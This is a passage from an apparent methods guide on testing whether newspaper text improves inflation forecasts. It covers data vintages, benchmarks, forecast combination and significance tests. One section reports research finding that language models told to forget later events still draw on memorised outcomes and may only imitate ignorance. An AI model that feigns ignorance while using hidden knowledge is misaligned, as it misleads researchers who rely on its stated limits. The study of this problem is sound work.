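Statistical offices revise output and employment figures after first publishing them, whereas old newspaper articles usually stay the same. If a researcher treats today's version of FRED-MD as the data available in 2008, the hard-data model receives figures that statisticians took years to correct. This usually makes the benchmark look too good and the news too weak by comparison. Letting later information into the text has the opposite effect, so a study that makes both mistakes could err in either direction.

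Forecasters can keep later revisions out of a test by using vintages, which are the data as they stood on a given date. The Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis keep archives of them. Arunkumar and colleagues used one vintage for each forecast and dated the forecast to the last day of the vintage's month, when everything in the vintage was already public.

When a series was missing from a vintage, Ellingsen and colleagues took it from the next vintage that had it and dropped the observations that would not yet have been released under the usual schedule. This keeps the timing right, but the numbers may include some revisions. Adämmer and colleagues used only the 98 indicators that were available at both the start and the end of their test, but a forecaster in 1999 could not have known which series would still exist in 2021. Both compromises are probably minor.

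Publication lags need separate treatment because figures are dated by the month they describe, not the month they were published. In an example from Adämmer and colleagues, a forecaster estimating December's figures at the end of December has that month's newspapers and financial prices, but only November's values for most other indicators. Forecasters call the incomplete last rows of the data set the ragged edge. Arunkumar and colleagues filled the gaps by extrapolating each series from its own last two monthly changes. Some factor models can work without filling them. Filling the gaps with the true values would give the benchmark data that had not yet been published. Dropping the incomplete month for both the news model and the benchmark would discard the timely information that is one of the main arguments for using news.

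Researchers also have to choose which published figure to score the forecasts against. Suppose one model forecasts GDP growth of 1.6% and another 2.4%. The first official figure is 1.5%, and two years later statisticians revise it to 2.5%. The first model is more accurate if forecasts are scored against the first release, but the second is more accurate against the revised figure. A trader cares about the first release, because markets react to it, while a historian cares about the revised one. Either choice is defensible if the researcher states it and applies it to every model.

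These problems are mostly smaller for consumer prices than for GDP, because the CPI is published sooner and revised less. The unadjusted CPI is normally final when published, and the statistical office revises only the seasonal adjustment, which it recalculates each year for the previous five years. The choice between first and final figures therefore hardly matters for twelve-month inflation. It matters a little for one-month changes in the seasonally adjusted index, and more for the personal consumption price index, which the Federal Reserve targets and which is revised with the national accounts. Vintages are still necessary for CPI forecasts, because the benchmark's inputs include output and employment, which are revised.

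### Language models that remember the outcome

These precautions don't help if a language model trained last year then scores the text. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of a 2007 newspaper article about housing. Based only on what was known in 2007, "optimistic" may be the best label for it, but a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis may use that later information and label it negative. Older and smaller models have the same problem if their training text runs past the period under test.

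Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested how much such models have memorised by asking GPT-4o for past economic figures, giving it only the variable's name and the date. Its training data ended in October 2023. For the 405 months from January 1990 to September 2023, its answers for US inflation were off by an average of 0.04 percentage points. For the next 17 months, the average error was 0.38 points. The error for unemployment rose from 0.03 to 0.26 points. The later samples are small, but an average error of 0.04 points over 33 years is too low to come from forecasting inflation.

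Many researchers tell the model to ignore what came later. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this with GDP growth, telling GPT-4o to ignore anything after the end of 2010. When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt, the model judged correctly whether growth exceeded 2.5% in 98% of the quarters after 2010, the same share as for earlier quarters. When the question itself repeated the instruction, the model refused to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and was right on 69% of the rest. This drop doesn't show that the model had forgotten the outcomes, because a model imitating ignorance would give the same answers. The paper proves, without assuming anything about how language models behave, that once a model has been trained on the outcome, neither good nor bad forecasts reveal what it could have predicted otherwise. A comparison with a model that cannot have seen the outcome can provide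 some of that information.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, check whether models follow such instructions. They request two forecasts with the same economic figures and the same order to ignore everything after a certain date, but tell the model the true date in one prompt and a date far beyond its release in the other. If the model follows the order, the forecasts should agree. None of the models they tested passed. One of their prompts gives the date as May 2005 and tells the model Kimi K2 to use no knowledge from after May 2002 except three current statistics. Kimi K2 forecast that the Federal Reserve's interest rate would be 5.0% a year later, which was exactly right. A model could fail the test while following the order, since a sensible forecaster might trust old patterns less in the distant future, but a failure is still a good reason to distrust the backtest.

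The problem extends beyond numbers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues report that Sarkar and Vafa (2024) found that Llama models listed Covid-19 among the risks firms faced before the pandemic.

Removing names and dates is the other common precaution. Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed GPT-4o the front-page headlines of the *Wall Street Journal*, about nine for each day, without their dates. It named the right month and year for 90% of the days before its cut-off and the exact day for 47%. For days after the cut-off, the figures were 21% and 8%. Removing company names hid the firm better in short texts than in longer ones. GPT-4o identified the firm 7.5% of the time from a single masked headline about one of the largest firms, compared with 1.4% for a random guess. It identified large firms 66% of the time from the opening statement of a masked earnings call. Masking may also remove words that the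 forecast needs.

Economic figures can give away the date as well. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in* *Consumer Confidence* is a good illustration:

 in that 2026 paper, the model gpt-6-luna received undated summaries of the economy for 147 months and named the exact month 81% of the time. The researchers then checked whether its forecasts of consumer confidence shared the errors in its recollections, and found no significant sign of it. A model can therefore recognise a period without its forecasts visibly drawing on that knowledge.

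### Models that stop at a date

The cleanest solution is to use a model trained on no text from after the forecast date. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two families of such models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. To check for leaks, they had each ChronoBERT version fill in the name of the president inaugurated after a given election. No version predicted a president first elected after its cut-off. This is weaker evidence for the earliest version, because it also predicted "Roosevelt" for 1992, an election before its cut-off.

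Such models are small. ChronoBERT has 149 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Llama 3.1 has 8 billion and is itself small by current standards. They also take a lot of work to make, because each cut-off date needs its own training run or at least its own update. They have the added benefit that they can capture older meanings of words. *NoLBERT* (2025), which describes a model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995, gives the example of "running a program", which once meant organising an event.

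Researchers can also use date-limited models to estimate the size of the bias. He and colleagues used news to pick stocks for the next day and compared the Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk. The ratio was 4.80 with ChronoBERT and 4.90 with Llama 3.1, whose training data covered the whole test period. The difference was not statistically significant, and they call the bias modest. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, made a closer comparison by using versions of the same 1.3-billion-parameter model. The ratio was 3.20 when each version was given only headlines from after its cut-off, and 3.65 when the 2024 version was given all of them. In a separate regression, they found that the advantage of later knowledge was highly significant.

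Stock returns may be a poor guide to inflation, however. There are tens of thousands of daily returns, few of which anyone writes about, but only twelve monthly inflation figures a year, which newspapers report widely. The most relevant evidence comes from Arunkumar and colleagues, who first asked seven open models from 2024 whether GDP growth in a given quarter had been above 2%, giving them only the date. Given one strong and one weak quarter, the models ranked the strong one higher between 66% and 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, but models that could not have known most of the answers reached up to 64%, apparently because they associate certain periods with growth. Six of the seven 2024 models still did significantly better than a date-limited model.

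The researchers then used the models to turn Federal Reserve statements and minutes into five numbers, such as the risk of inflation, and added these to a model estimating current GDP growth and inflation. When the numbers came from models trained on later text instead of date-limited models, the RMSE ranged from 0.9% higher to 3.4% lower for GDP, and from 4.2% higher to 0.9% lower for CPI inflation. None of these differences was significant after correction for the number of tests. But the GDP test could reliably detect only reductions of about 9% to 13%, so it could easily have missed a leak of a few percent. Reductions that large would exceed the whole advantage of news over FRED-MD in the study by Larsen and colleagues.

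A language model is probably much more likely to reproduce an inflation rate from its training data when the researcher asks for the rate itself than when the researcher asks for five scores for a document. Arunkumar and colleagues note that one well-known set of inflation forecasts, obtained from Google's PaLM by Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024), covers 2019–2023, years that were included in the model's training data.

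Forecasting figures before they are released keeps later information out of the test entirely. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four language models with web search estimate 16 US indicators every hour until the official release. Over six months, the best model, GPT-5, tied with the consensus of professional economists on the study's main score. Such tests are slow, because six months include only about six CPI reports, and covering several recessions would take decades.

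### A checklist for published studies

1. Do the articles used to fit the topics end before the first forecast? If not, treat the reported gain as a likely overestimate.
2. Who chose the words, and when? Be suspicious of any term that became common because of an event in the test period.
3. Do word weights, averages and trends use only earlier dates?
4. Does the benchmark use vintages, and does each model get everything that was public on the forecast date and nothing else?
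5. At horizon h, do the outcomes used for training end before the forecast date?
6. Is the target the first release or a revised figure? For GDP the answer can change the winner.
7. Did the researchers choose their settings on months outside the test?
8. If a language model read the text, does its training data end before the test begins? An instruction to forget, or a masked date, is not a substitute.

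## Choosing the benchmarks and fitting both sides alike

How good a news-based forecast looks depends on the benchmark. If, between 1990 and 2015, such a forecast of inflation over the next twelve months had been exactly as accurate as assuming that the past year's inflation would continue, its RMSE would have been 18% lower than that of a standard autoregression but 30% higher than that of a random forest fitted to FRED-MD. Both figures are calculated from the errors that *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2019) reported for about twenty models, none of which used news.

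### Forecasts from past inflation

Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, made the case for the simplest benchmark, known as a random walk:

forecast for the next 12 months = inflation over the past 12 months

Over about 15 years ending in 1999, none of three sets of inflation forecasts built on unemployment, including the Federal Reserve Board's own, was more accurate than a random walk. The random walk has no coefficients to estimate, so it cannot overfit, but it misses every turning point.

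Some studies also use the name "random walk" for a weaker benchmark, which forecasts that inflation in every future month will equal inflation in the latest month. One month of cheap petrol then distorts the forecast for every month ahead. Medeiros and colleagues used this one-month version to forecast single months and the twelve-month version to forecast the year as a whole. The UC-SV model described below had an RMSE 22% lower than the random walk's when forecasting the single month a year ahead, but only 9% lower when forecasting the whole year.

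An autoregression predicts inflation from its own recent values. If π(t) is inflation in month t, then

forecast of π(t+h) = a + b₁ × π(t) + b₂ × π(t−1) + … + bₚ × π(t−p+1)

When the b's add up to less than one, the forecast drifts back towards average inflation in the fitting period. This helps while inflation fluctuates around a stable average but hurts once the average has moved. Over twelve months, the autoregression of Medeiros and colleagues had an RMSE 22% higher than the random walk's, so it would have been too weak to serve as the only benchmark for that period. This was probably because their data began in 1960 and the average still reflected the 1970s.

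Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, proposed a model that lets the average move. The unobserved-components model with stochastic volatility (UC-SV) splits inflation into a trend and a temporary part:

π(t) = trend(t) + temporary part(t)

trend(t) = trend(t−1) + shock(t)

The forecast at every horizon is the latest estimate of the trend, which changes roughly as follows:

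new trend = old trend + g × (latest inflation − old trend)

With a trend of 2%, a reading of 6% and g = 0.2, the new trend is 2.8%. The typical sizes of the shocks to the trend and of the temporary movements vary over time. This changes g, which is high when the trend has been moving and low when inflation's movements have been mostly temporary. Stock and Watson found that models with more variables did not easily improve on this one, which is why it became a standard benchmark.

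### Phillips curves and surveys

A Phillips curve adds the state of the economy, usually unemployment, on the theory that prices rise faster when workers are scarce. A common form is

future inflation − current inflation = a + b × (recent changes in inflation) + c × (recent unemployment) + error

with several past values of each. Stock and Watson, in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, tested 192 forecasting procedures on US data from 1953 to early 2008. Phillips curves beat an autoregression almost continuously from 1965 to 1990, with an exception around the fall in oil prices in 1986. After about 1985 they did no better on average than the best models that used only past inflation. The average conceals good and bad spells, however. The curves helped in the late 1990s and did harm in the middle of that decade. A test of news on one such spell could easily reach the opposite conclusion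 from a test on the next.

Researchers can use survey forecasts as a benchmark without fitting a model. The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) collects forecasts from a panel of economists each quarter, and researchers normally use the median. Panellists can take account of a tax change announced last week or a known quirk in a price index. In *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026), most statistical and machine-learning models did not meaningfully improve on the SPF for quarterly inflation before the pandemic, which agrees with earlier research.

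### One equation for hard data and news

Most news studies put everything into a single direct forecasting equation:

inflation from month t to t+h = a + Σ bⱼ × π(t−j) + Σ cᵢ × hardᵢ(t) + Σ dₖ × newsₖ(t) + error

The first sum covers past inflation, the second covers indicators such as employment and interest rates, and the third covers topic shares or sentiment. The equation is an autoregression if every c and d is zero, and a hard-data model if only the d's are zero. Both simpler models are nested in the full one, which complicates significance tests.

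A direct forecast uses a separate equation for each horizon, linking today's data to the outcome h months later. The alternative is to forecast one month ahead and feed the result back in until the forecast reaches month h. The forecaster would then also have to predict next month's news coverage of topics such as health care or aviation, and errors in those predictions would carry through to the inflation forecast. A direct equation avoids this, but the h-month outcomes from successive months overlap, so 360 months of data contain far fewer than 360 independent observations of twelve-month inflation.

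### More predictors than months

A regression on four monthly values of each of 120 indicators and 80 topics has 800 coefficients, but thirty years of data contain only 360 months. Ordinary least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors, then has infinitely many solutions that fit the past data perfectly. Forecasters have several methods for handling this problem.

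The first family penalises large coefficients. The LASSO minimises

sum of squared errors + λ × Σ |coefficient|

and ridge regression replaces the absolute values with squares. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two uncorrelated predictors on the same scale have least-squares coefficients of 0.50 and 0.08. A LASSO penalty that takes 0.10 off each leaves 0.40 and 0. A ridge penalty that shrinks both by a fifth leaves 0.40 and 0.064. The LASSO thus drops weak predictors, and when several are nearly identical it tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. The elastic net uses a mixture of the two penalties and is more likely to keep similar predictors together.

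Principal components compress the predictors before the regression. The first component is the weighted sum of all the series that captures the most of their joint variation, the second captures the most of what remains, and so on. The forecast is then

a + (terms in past inflation) + f₁ × F₁(t) + … + f₄ × F₄(t)

where the F's are the components, usually called factors. The calculation of the factors ignores inflation, so a factor can summarise the economy well and still be a poor guide to prices. Medeiros and colleagues tried selecting the series in advance for their link to inflation, which hardly helped.

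Random forests drop the assumption of a straight-line relation. A regression tree divides past months by yes-or-no questions, such as whether unemployment was above 6% and then whether house prices were rising, and forecasts the average of the outcomes in the matching group. A single tree is unstable, so a forest averages many:

forecast = (tree 1 + tree 2 + … + tree B) / B

Medeiros and colleagues grew a random forest of 500 trees. They fitted each tree to randomly resampled blocks of past months, considered a random third of the predictors at each split, and stopped splitting when about five observations remained in a group. Because each tree's forecast is an average of past outcomes, the forest cannot forecast inflation above the highest rate in its training data.

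With 508 predictors from FRED-MD, the random forest had the lowest RMSE at 11 of the 15 horizons. For inflation over the next twelve months, its RMSE relative to the random walk was 0.77, compared with 0.89 for ridge regression, 0.98 for the LASSO and 1.17 for the factor model. The forest also did best at twelve months in a separate test on real-time vintages from 2001 to 2015. Researchers who want to show that news adds to hard data should therefore include a random forest among their hard-data benchmarks, at least for those years.

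### Tuning in time order

Forecasters usually choose λ by cross-validation. They hold back part of the training data, fit the model on the rest with several values of λ, and keep the value that predicts the held-back part best. Many programs pick the held-back months at random, which is a mistake here because inflation over the year from January shares eleven months with inflation over the year from February. If January is held back while February stays in the training set, the training data already include most of the outcome being predicted, and cross-validation will tend to choose too weak a penalty.

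A better method keeps the months in order. The researcher might fit on 1990–1999 and score on 2001–2002, then fit on 1990–2001 and score on 2003–2004, each time leaving a gap at least as long as the horizon. Stevanović (2026) used ordered splits like these, with an expanding training set, in *Who Saw It Coming?* Random splits that use only months before the forecast date leak nothing into the final test, but they put whichever model depends most on its penalty at a disadvantage, usually the one with the most predictors. Medeiros and colleagues instead set λ with the Bayesian information criterion, a formula that weighs fit against the number of coefficients and requires no held-out data.

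### Monthly news and quarterly outcomes

Consumer prices come out monthly, as news series do, but GDP is quarterly. A simple solution is to average each topic over the quarter, which gives March the same weight as January. Mixed data sampling, or MIDAS, gives every month its own place in the equation. Ellingsen and colleagues used the unrestricted version, in which each month also has its own coefficient:

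growth in quarter q+h = a + b₀ × x(latest month) + b₁ × x(one month earlier) + … + b₆ × x(six months earlier) + error

With 80 topics, the equation has 560 coefficients, and the first training sample, from 1985 to 1995, had 44 quarters. The researchers estimated the equation with the LASSO, with a random forest and with three principal components.

A forecaster in January has no figures for February or March. Ellingsen and colleagues filled these gaps with each predictor's average up to that date, which assumes the missing months would be ordinary. They did the same for hard indicators whose January values had not yet been published, so this crude method probably weakens forecasts from hard data more than forecasts from news. This could explain some of the advantage of news early in a quarter.

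### The surge of 2021–2023

US inflation rose in 2021 to rates not seen for forty years, and standard models badly underpredicted it. Using only information up to December 2020, Stevanović forecast inflation for each month of 2021, when it averaged 6.9% at an annual rate. A simple autoregression with one added term for the latest error forecast an average of 3.5%. Five machine-learning methods, including a random forest and a neural network, used about 128 FRED-MD indicators and forecast an average of 3.0%.

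He then fitted the simple model to 1973–1980 alone and got 6.2%. He explains that decades of low inflation dominated the training data, so a more sophisticated algorithm could not help. Hindsight is hard to rule out in the choice of the 1970s, although he reports using the same analogy in May 2021, and 34 of the 56 training windows he tried gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%. The argument matters for news because many digital archives begin in the 1980s. Ellingsen and colleagues' archive begins in 1985, and they cut FRED-MD to the same dates. This makes the comparison of information fair, but a real forecaster could have kept the earlier hard data.

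Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, reproduced the main results of Medeiros and colleagues and extended the test to October 2022. Random forests lost their lead in 2020–2022, when a stochastic volatility model and some boosting methods (which add trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it) were more accurate. In Brazil, however, Boaretto and Medeiros (2023) found that a forest that also used the separate components of the price index forecast very well from the pandemic onwards at medium and longer horizons.

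In November 2026 the ECB published a new kind of trend model, by Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π*. In UC-SV, random shocks move the trend. Here a neural network moves it, using 122 FRED-MD indicators:

trend(t) = 0.995 × trend(t−1) + 0.005 × network(indicators up to month t)

One version of the trend is fitted to current inflation and another, the forward-looking trend, to inflation over the following year. Montes-Galdón re-estimated the model every month from December 2020 to November 2023. Its forecasts for the next twelve months had an RMSE 15–18% below that of UC-SV and 24–26% below that of the random walk. Their RMSE was 4–7% higher than that of a plain autoregression with twelve lags, though the difference was not significant. The abstract mentions only the first two comparisons. All the estimates used data as revised by September 2026, which may slightly favour a model with 122 indicators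 over rivals that use only the CPI.

The table shows these results beside those for the earlier period. The 1990–2015 column comes from Medeiros and colleagues and gives RMSE relative to the random walk. The other columns come from Montes-Galdón and give RMSE in percentage points for the dates of twelve quarterly SPF surveys. All the forecasts are for inflation over the next twelve months.

| Forecast | 1990–2015 | Rise (2021 to mid-2022) | Fall (mid-2022 to 2023) | 2021–2023 |
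|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.00 | 3.46 | 3.02 | 3.25 |
| Autoregression | 1.22 | 2.47 | 1.69 | 2.12 |
| UC-SV | 0.91 | 2.82 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Factor model on FRED-MD | 1.17 | – | – | – |
| Random forest on FRED-MD | 0.77 | – | – | – |
| ECB model, forward-looking trend | – | 2.15–2.25 | 2.13–2.25 | 2.14–2.25 |
| Professional forecasters | – | 4.29 | 0.51 | 3.05 |

The autoregression went from much worse than the random walk to much better. The two versions differ in detail, but the change is a reason not to choose one benchmark for all periods. The professional forecasters' record is even more uneven. In early 2021 they expected inflation of 2.0% over the next year (2.2% in an October draft of the ECB paper), while the forward-looking trend implied nearly 4%. Inflation turned out to be 7.3%. From the third quarter of 2022, the professionals' forecasts were far more accurate than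 those of every model. But twelve surveys with overlapping forecast years, all from one episode, are very little evidence.

Some households forecast inflation better than the professionals early on. Stevanović reports that in February 2021 the median respondent over 60 in the New York Fed's consumer survey expected 4.0% inflation, against 3.0% among those under 40. By the middle of the year the older group expected nearly 6%. He attributes their higher expectations to their memory of the 1970s. But older people had also given higher answers when inflation was stable before 2020, so part of their success may come from a constant tendency to give high answers, which happened to be closer to the truth in 2021.

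### Four comparisons

Studies of news usually report at least one of four comparisons, and a win in one does not imply a win in another.

Testing news alone against an autoregression shows whether the text contains anything useful that past inflation lacks. But a news series that only repeats published figures can pass this test.

Testing news alone against hard data, with the same algorithm, shows which data set would be better if a forecaster could have only one. The choice of algorithm can still favour one side, because the two kinds of data suit different algorithms. Ellingsen and colleagues found that the random forest was the best of their three methods in 85% of cases with news but in under half with hard data, so using only forests would favour news. They compared the best news model with the best hard-data model, which avoids that problem but means choosing both models after seeing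 the results. They also left past values of the target out of both models so that the comparison was only between news and hard data, although including them tended to improve the forecasts.

For a forecaster who already has FRED-MD, the most useful comparison is between hard data with and without news. Even if news forecasts worse than hard data alone, it can improve a model that uses both, provided that its errors are different. If the errors are the same, adding news doesn't help, however well it forecasts by itself. A failure to improve the forecasts is harder to interpret than an improvement, because eighty extra predictors give the algorithm more chances to fit noise, which can cancel out a real but small benefit.

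Comparing a news model with professional forecasters is useful to institutions that already employ economists, who also read the newspapers. Panellists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) answer by the middle month of the quarter, so a news forecast made at the end of the quarter would have an extra month or more of information. Montes-Galdón matched each survey with a model estimated on data up to the first month of the quarter. When inflation rose in 2021–2022, even the random walk beat the SPF, so beating the SPF in that period would be weak evidence for a news model.

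### Better data or a better algorithm

The most common flaw in such comparisons is changing the data and the algorithm at the same time. A study might fit a random forest to 80 news topics, find that its RMSE is 30% lower than an autoregression's, and attribute the gain to the newspapers. But Medeiros and colleagues' random forest, which used no newspaper data, beat their autoregression by 37% for twelve-month inflation in 1990–2015. A news-based forest with a 30% gain in those years would have been less accurate than theirs.

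Medeiros and colleagues also isolated the effect of the algorithm. At twelve months, a variant of the LASSO had an RMSE 0.96 times that of the random walk. When they gave the predictors it had selected to a random forest, the ratio fell to 0.80, a reduction of 17% with no new information. They also used the predictors chosen by the forest's trees in linear regressions, which had a ratio of 0.94. They conclude that both the choice of predictors and the non-linear form matter. The non-linear form seems to account for most of the improvement at twelve months, but it made no difference at one month.

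The same confusion can affect claims about recessions. The forest outperformed the other models by more in recessions than in expansions, but with only 34 recession months out of 312, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. If a news-based forest also does better in recessions than an autoregression, the reason could be the forest method rather than the news text.

The remedy is to test both a linear model and a forest, each with and without news. The models with and without news need the same target, training months, number of lags, treatment of missing figures and amount of tuning. Equal tuning is the easiest of these to neglect, because researchers who have spent a year building a news data set will naturally try more settings on it than on a benchmark they downloaded. Identical treatment can also be unfair, as with the shortened hard data above, so the best study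 would also report how each side performs with everything a real forecaster would have given it.

### Combining forecasts

Forecasters rarely have to choose one model. They can average two:

combined forecast = w × news forecast + (1 − w) × hard-data forecast

Let N and H be the RMSEs of the news and hard-data forecasts, and C the average product of their errors. If neither forecast is biased, the weight that minimises the squared error is

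w = (H² − C) / (H² + N² − 2C)

Suppose H is 1.0 and N is 1.2. If the errors are uncorrelated, C is zero, the best weight on the news forecast is 0.41, and the combined RMSE is 0.77, well below that of either forecast alone. Equal weights would give 0.78. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, C is 1.08 and the best weight is negative, so a forecaster who rules out negative weights would ignore the news forecast, even though it is as accurate as before. The high correlation is closer to what Medeiros and colleagues found among their hard-data models, whose errors were so similar that averaging the forecasts brought no significant gain.

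In practice, forecasters have to estimate the weights from past errors. Ellingsen and colleagues combined six forecasts, made by applying three algorithms to two data sets each. They chose the weights that would have minimised squared errors up to each date, requiring that no weight be negative and that they add up to one. They began with 24 past forecasts, which is few for estimating six weights. Equal weights need no estimation and, as in the example, may lose very little accuracy. Estimated weights also react late, because at a horizon of twelve months the latest known error comes from a forecast made a year ago. And because the news weight cannot fall below zero, chance alone will often make it positive, so a positive weight is weak evidence that news helps.

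A fixed weight suits a data source badly if the source improves forecasts only some of the time. In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Gao, Hazell and colleagues (2026) found that individual UK prices improved on a benchmark based only on past inflation in the volatile period after 2020, but not before. Their adaptive combination uses the price data only while those data have been performing well. It was about as accurate as the benchmark before 2020 and more accurate at every horizon afterwards. The same design could suit news if news also helps only in some periods, as long as each period lasts long enough for the forecaster to notice the improvement.

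## Testing whether a lower error is more than luck

A news-based forecast can beat its benchmark by chance, especially when a few months with large misses determine the RMSE. Significance tests estimate the probability that a gap at least this large would arise by chance if the two forecasts were equally good. If that probability is below 5%, researchers call the gap significant at the 5% level. The tests define "equally good" differently, so the same forecasts can pass one test and fail another.

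### The Diebold–Mariano test

Most forecasting papers use a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. It starts from the difference in squared errors for each forecast:

d = (benchmark error)² − (news error)²

A positive d means that the news-based forecast was closer. The average d is the gap between the two mean squared errors, and the test statistic is

DM = average d / standard error of average d

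If the two sets of forecasts are equally accurate and there are many of them, DM is roughly normally distributed around zero and exceeds 1.645 only about 5% of the time. Researchers who also want to know whether the news-based forecasts are less accurate use a two-sided test, with cut-offs of ±1.96. The calculation requires only the two sets of errors, so it works for survey forecasts as well as model forecasts.

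The standard error is the hard part. Because successive twelve-month outcomes overlap, a single jump in oil prices affects many of the errors, and the d's are correlated. The usual formula allows for this by adding the covariances between d's up to h − 1 months apart:

variance of average d = [γ(0) + 2γ(1) + 2γ(2) + … + 2γ(h−1)] / T

Here T is the number of forecasts, γ(0) is the variance of d, and γ(j) is the covariance between values of d that are j months apart.

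Twenty years of monthly data give 240 twelve-month forecasts, but only 20 that do not overlap. If each twelve-month error is the sum of twelve independent, normally distributed monthly surprises of the same typical size, the correct standard error is about 2.8 times the one that ignores the overlap. The 240 forecasts then carry about as much information as 30 independent ones.

This makes realistic gains very hard to detect. Suppose news cuts mean squared error by 15%, the gain over FRED-MD that Larsen and colleagues found, and the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.9. DM would average about 2.8 with 240 one-month forecasts but about 1.0 with 240 twelve-month forecasts, so at twelve months the test would usually miss a real gain. An insignificant result at that horizon is therefore only weak evidence that news doesn't improve forecasts.

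### Small samples

The variance formula tends to give too low a figure when there are few forecasts, which makes DM too large. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed what is now the standard correction. They multiply DM by

√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

and compare the result with Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. For 240 monthly forecasts at a horizon of twelve months, the factor is 0.95 and hardly matters. For twelve quarterly forecasts of the coming year (h = 4), like those in the ECB's comparison for 2021–2023, it is 0.71. A DM of 2.0 then shrinks to 1.4, while the two-sided cut-off rises from 1.96 to 2.20.

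The test can fail when there are very few forecasts, because negative covariance estimates can make the estimated variance negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) simulated how often this happens in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*. At a horizon of six periods, the variance estimate was negative in about 20% of samples of 16 forecasts and over 40% of samples of eight, but rarely in samples of 64. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative variance as zero, but that makes the statistic infinite, so a two-sided test counts every such case as significant.

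The method in Coroneo and Iacone (2015), *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples*, did best in these simulations. It uses a variance estimate that cannot be negative and cut-offs that allow for the uncertainty in that estimate. Clark and McCracken, in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, likewise found that choosing the variance estimator carefully makes tests of multistep forecasts more accurate.

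### Why useless predictors raise the error

When a regression for inflation includes ten news topics that have no true relation to it, least squares still gives them small coefficients, because each topic matches past inflation slightly by chance. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, calculate the effect in a simple case. Adding k useless predictors lowers the sum of squared errors in the fitting sample by an average of k times the error variance, and raises it by the same average amount in a new sample of the same size. With ten topics and 200 months in each sample, the mean squared error is about 5% too low in the fitting sample and about 5% too high in the new one.

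The plain DM test is biased against news when the news model nests the benchmark, meaning that it is the benchmark plus some topics. If the topics have no predictive power, estimating their coefficients only adds error, so the news model should do worse than the benchmark and DM centres on a negative number instead of zero. The topics have to improve the forecast enough to offset this error before DM reaches zero on average.

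The bias can be severe. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra predictors were useless. A test at the 10% level should have given false positives 10% of the time, but the plain test's median rate was 0.8%. A larger fitting sample doesn't solve the problem, because the useless predictors' coefficients shrink towards zero as the sample grows and the two forecasts converge. The numerator and denominator of the DM statistic then both approach zero, and the normal distribution no longer applies.

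### The Clark–West adjustment

Clark and West's remedy follows from a little algebra. Let y be the outcome, b the benchmark forecast and n the news-based forecast. The news error is the benchmark error minus the distance between the forecasts:

y − n = (y − b) − (n − b)

Squaring both sides gives

(y − n)² = (y − b)² − 2(y − b)(n − b) + (n − b)²

and so the difference in squared errors is

d = (y − b)² − (y − n)² = 2(y − b)(n − b) − (n − b)²

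If the topics are worthless, they cannot predict the benchmark's error, so 2(y − b)(n − b) averages about zero. The remaining term, −(n − b)², is never positive. It is the cost of having estimated coefficients that should have been zero, and Clark and West add it back:

adjusted d = (y − b)² − [(y − n)² − (n − b)²] = 2(y − b)(n − b)

They divide the average adjusted d by its standard error and compare the result with 1.282 for a one-sided test at the 10% level, or 1.645 at 5%. The last expression is also the easiest way to understand the test, because it is positive whenever the news moved the forecast away from the benchmark in the right direction, even if the forecast moved much too far.

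In the same 48 sets of simulations, the adjusted test's false positive rate at the 10% level ranged from 5% to 10%, with a median of 8%. The adjusted test also detected real effects more often than the plain test. In one simulation based on stock returns, the larger model's mean squared error would have been about 5% lower than the smaller model's if its coefficients had been known exactly. With 120 months for fitting and 360 for testing, the adjusted test detected this advantage 19% of the time and the plain test 3%.

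The supporting theory assumes models fitted by least squares. At long horizons, when the larger model has several extra predictors, the right cut-offs also depend on the data. In *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (2010), Clark and McCracken recommend a bootstrap for such cases. The researcher generates many artificial histories in which the benchmark is true, computes the statistic in each, and checks how many of these values exceed the one from the actual data. *A Comparison of Some Out-of-sample Tests of Predictability in Iterated Multi-step-ahead Forecasts* (2016) reports that the ordinary cut-offs almost always give a tolerable rate of false positives for forecasts made by repeating a one-step forecast, but most news studies use direct forecasts.

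Data revisions can also distort these tests. Clark and McCracken report that if early figures contain measurement errors that statisticians later remove, the standard test statistics for nested models can grow without limit even when the extra predictors are useless. This should hardly affect tests on the CPI, but it is a reason for caution with GDP.

### A worked example

Here are four invented outcomes for inflation, with a forecast from a benchmark and one from a model that adds news to it, all one period ahead:

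| Outcome | Benchmark | News | Squared error, benchmark | Squared error, news | d | (n − b)² | Adjusted d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
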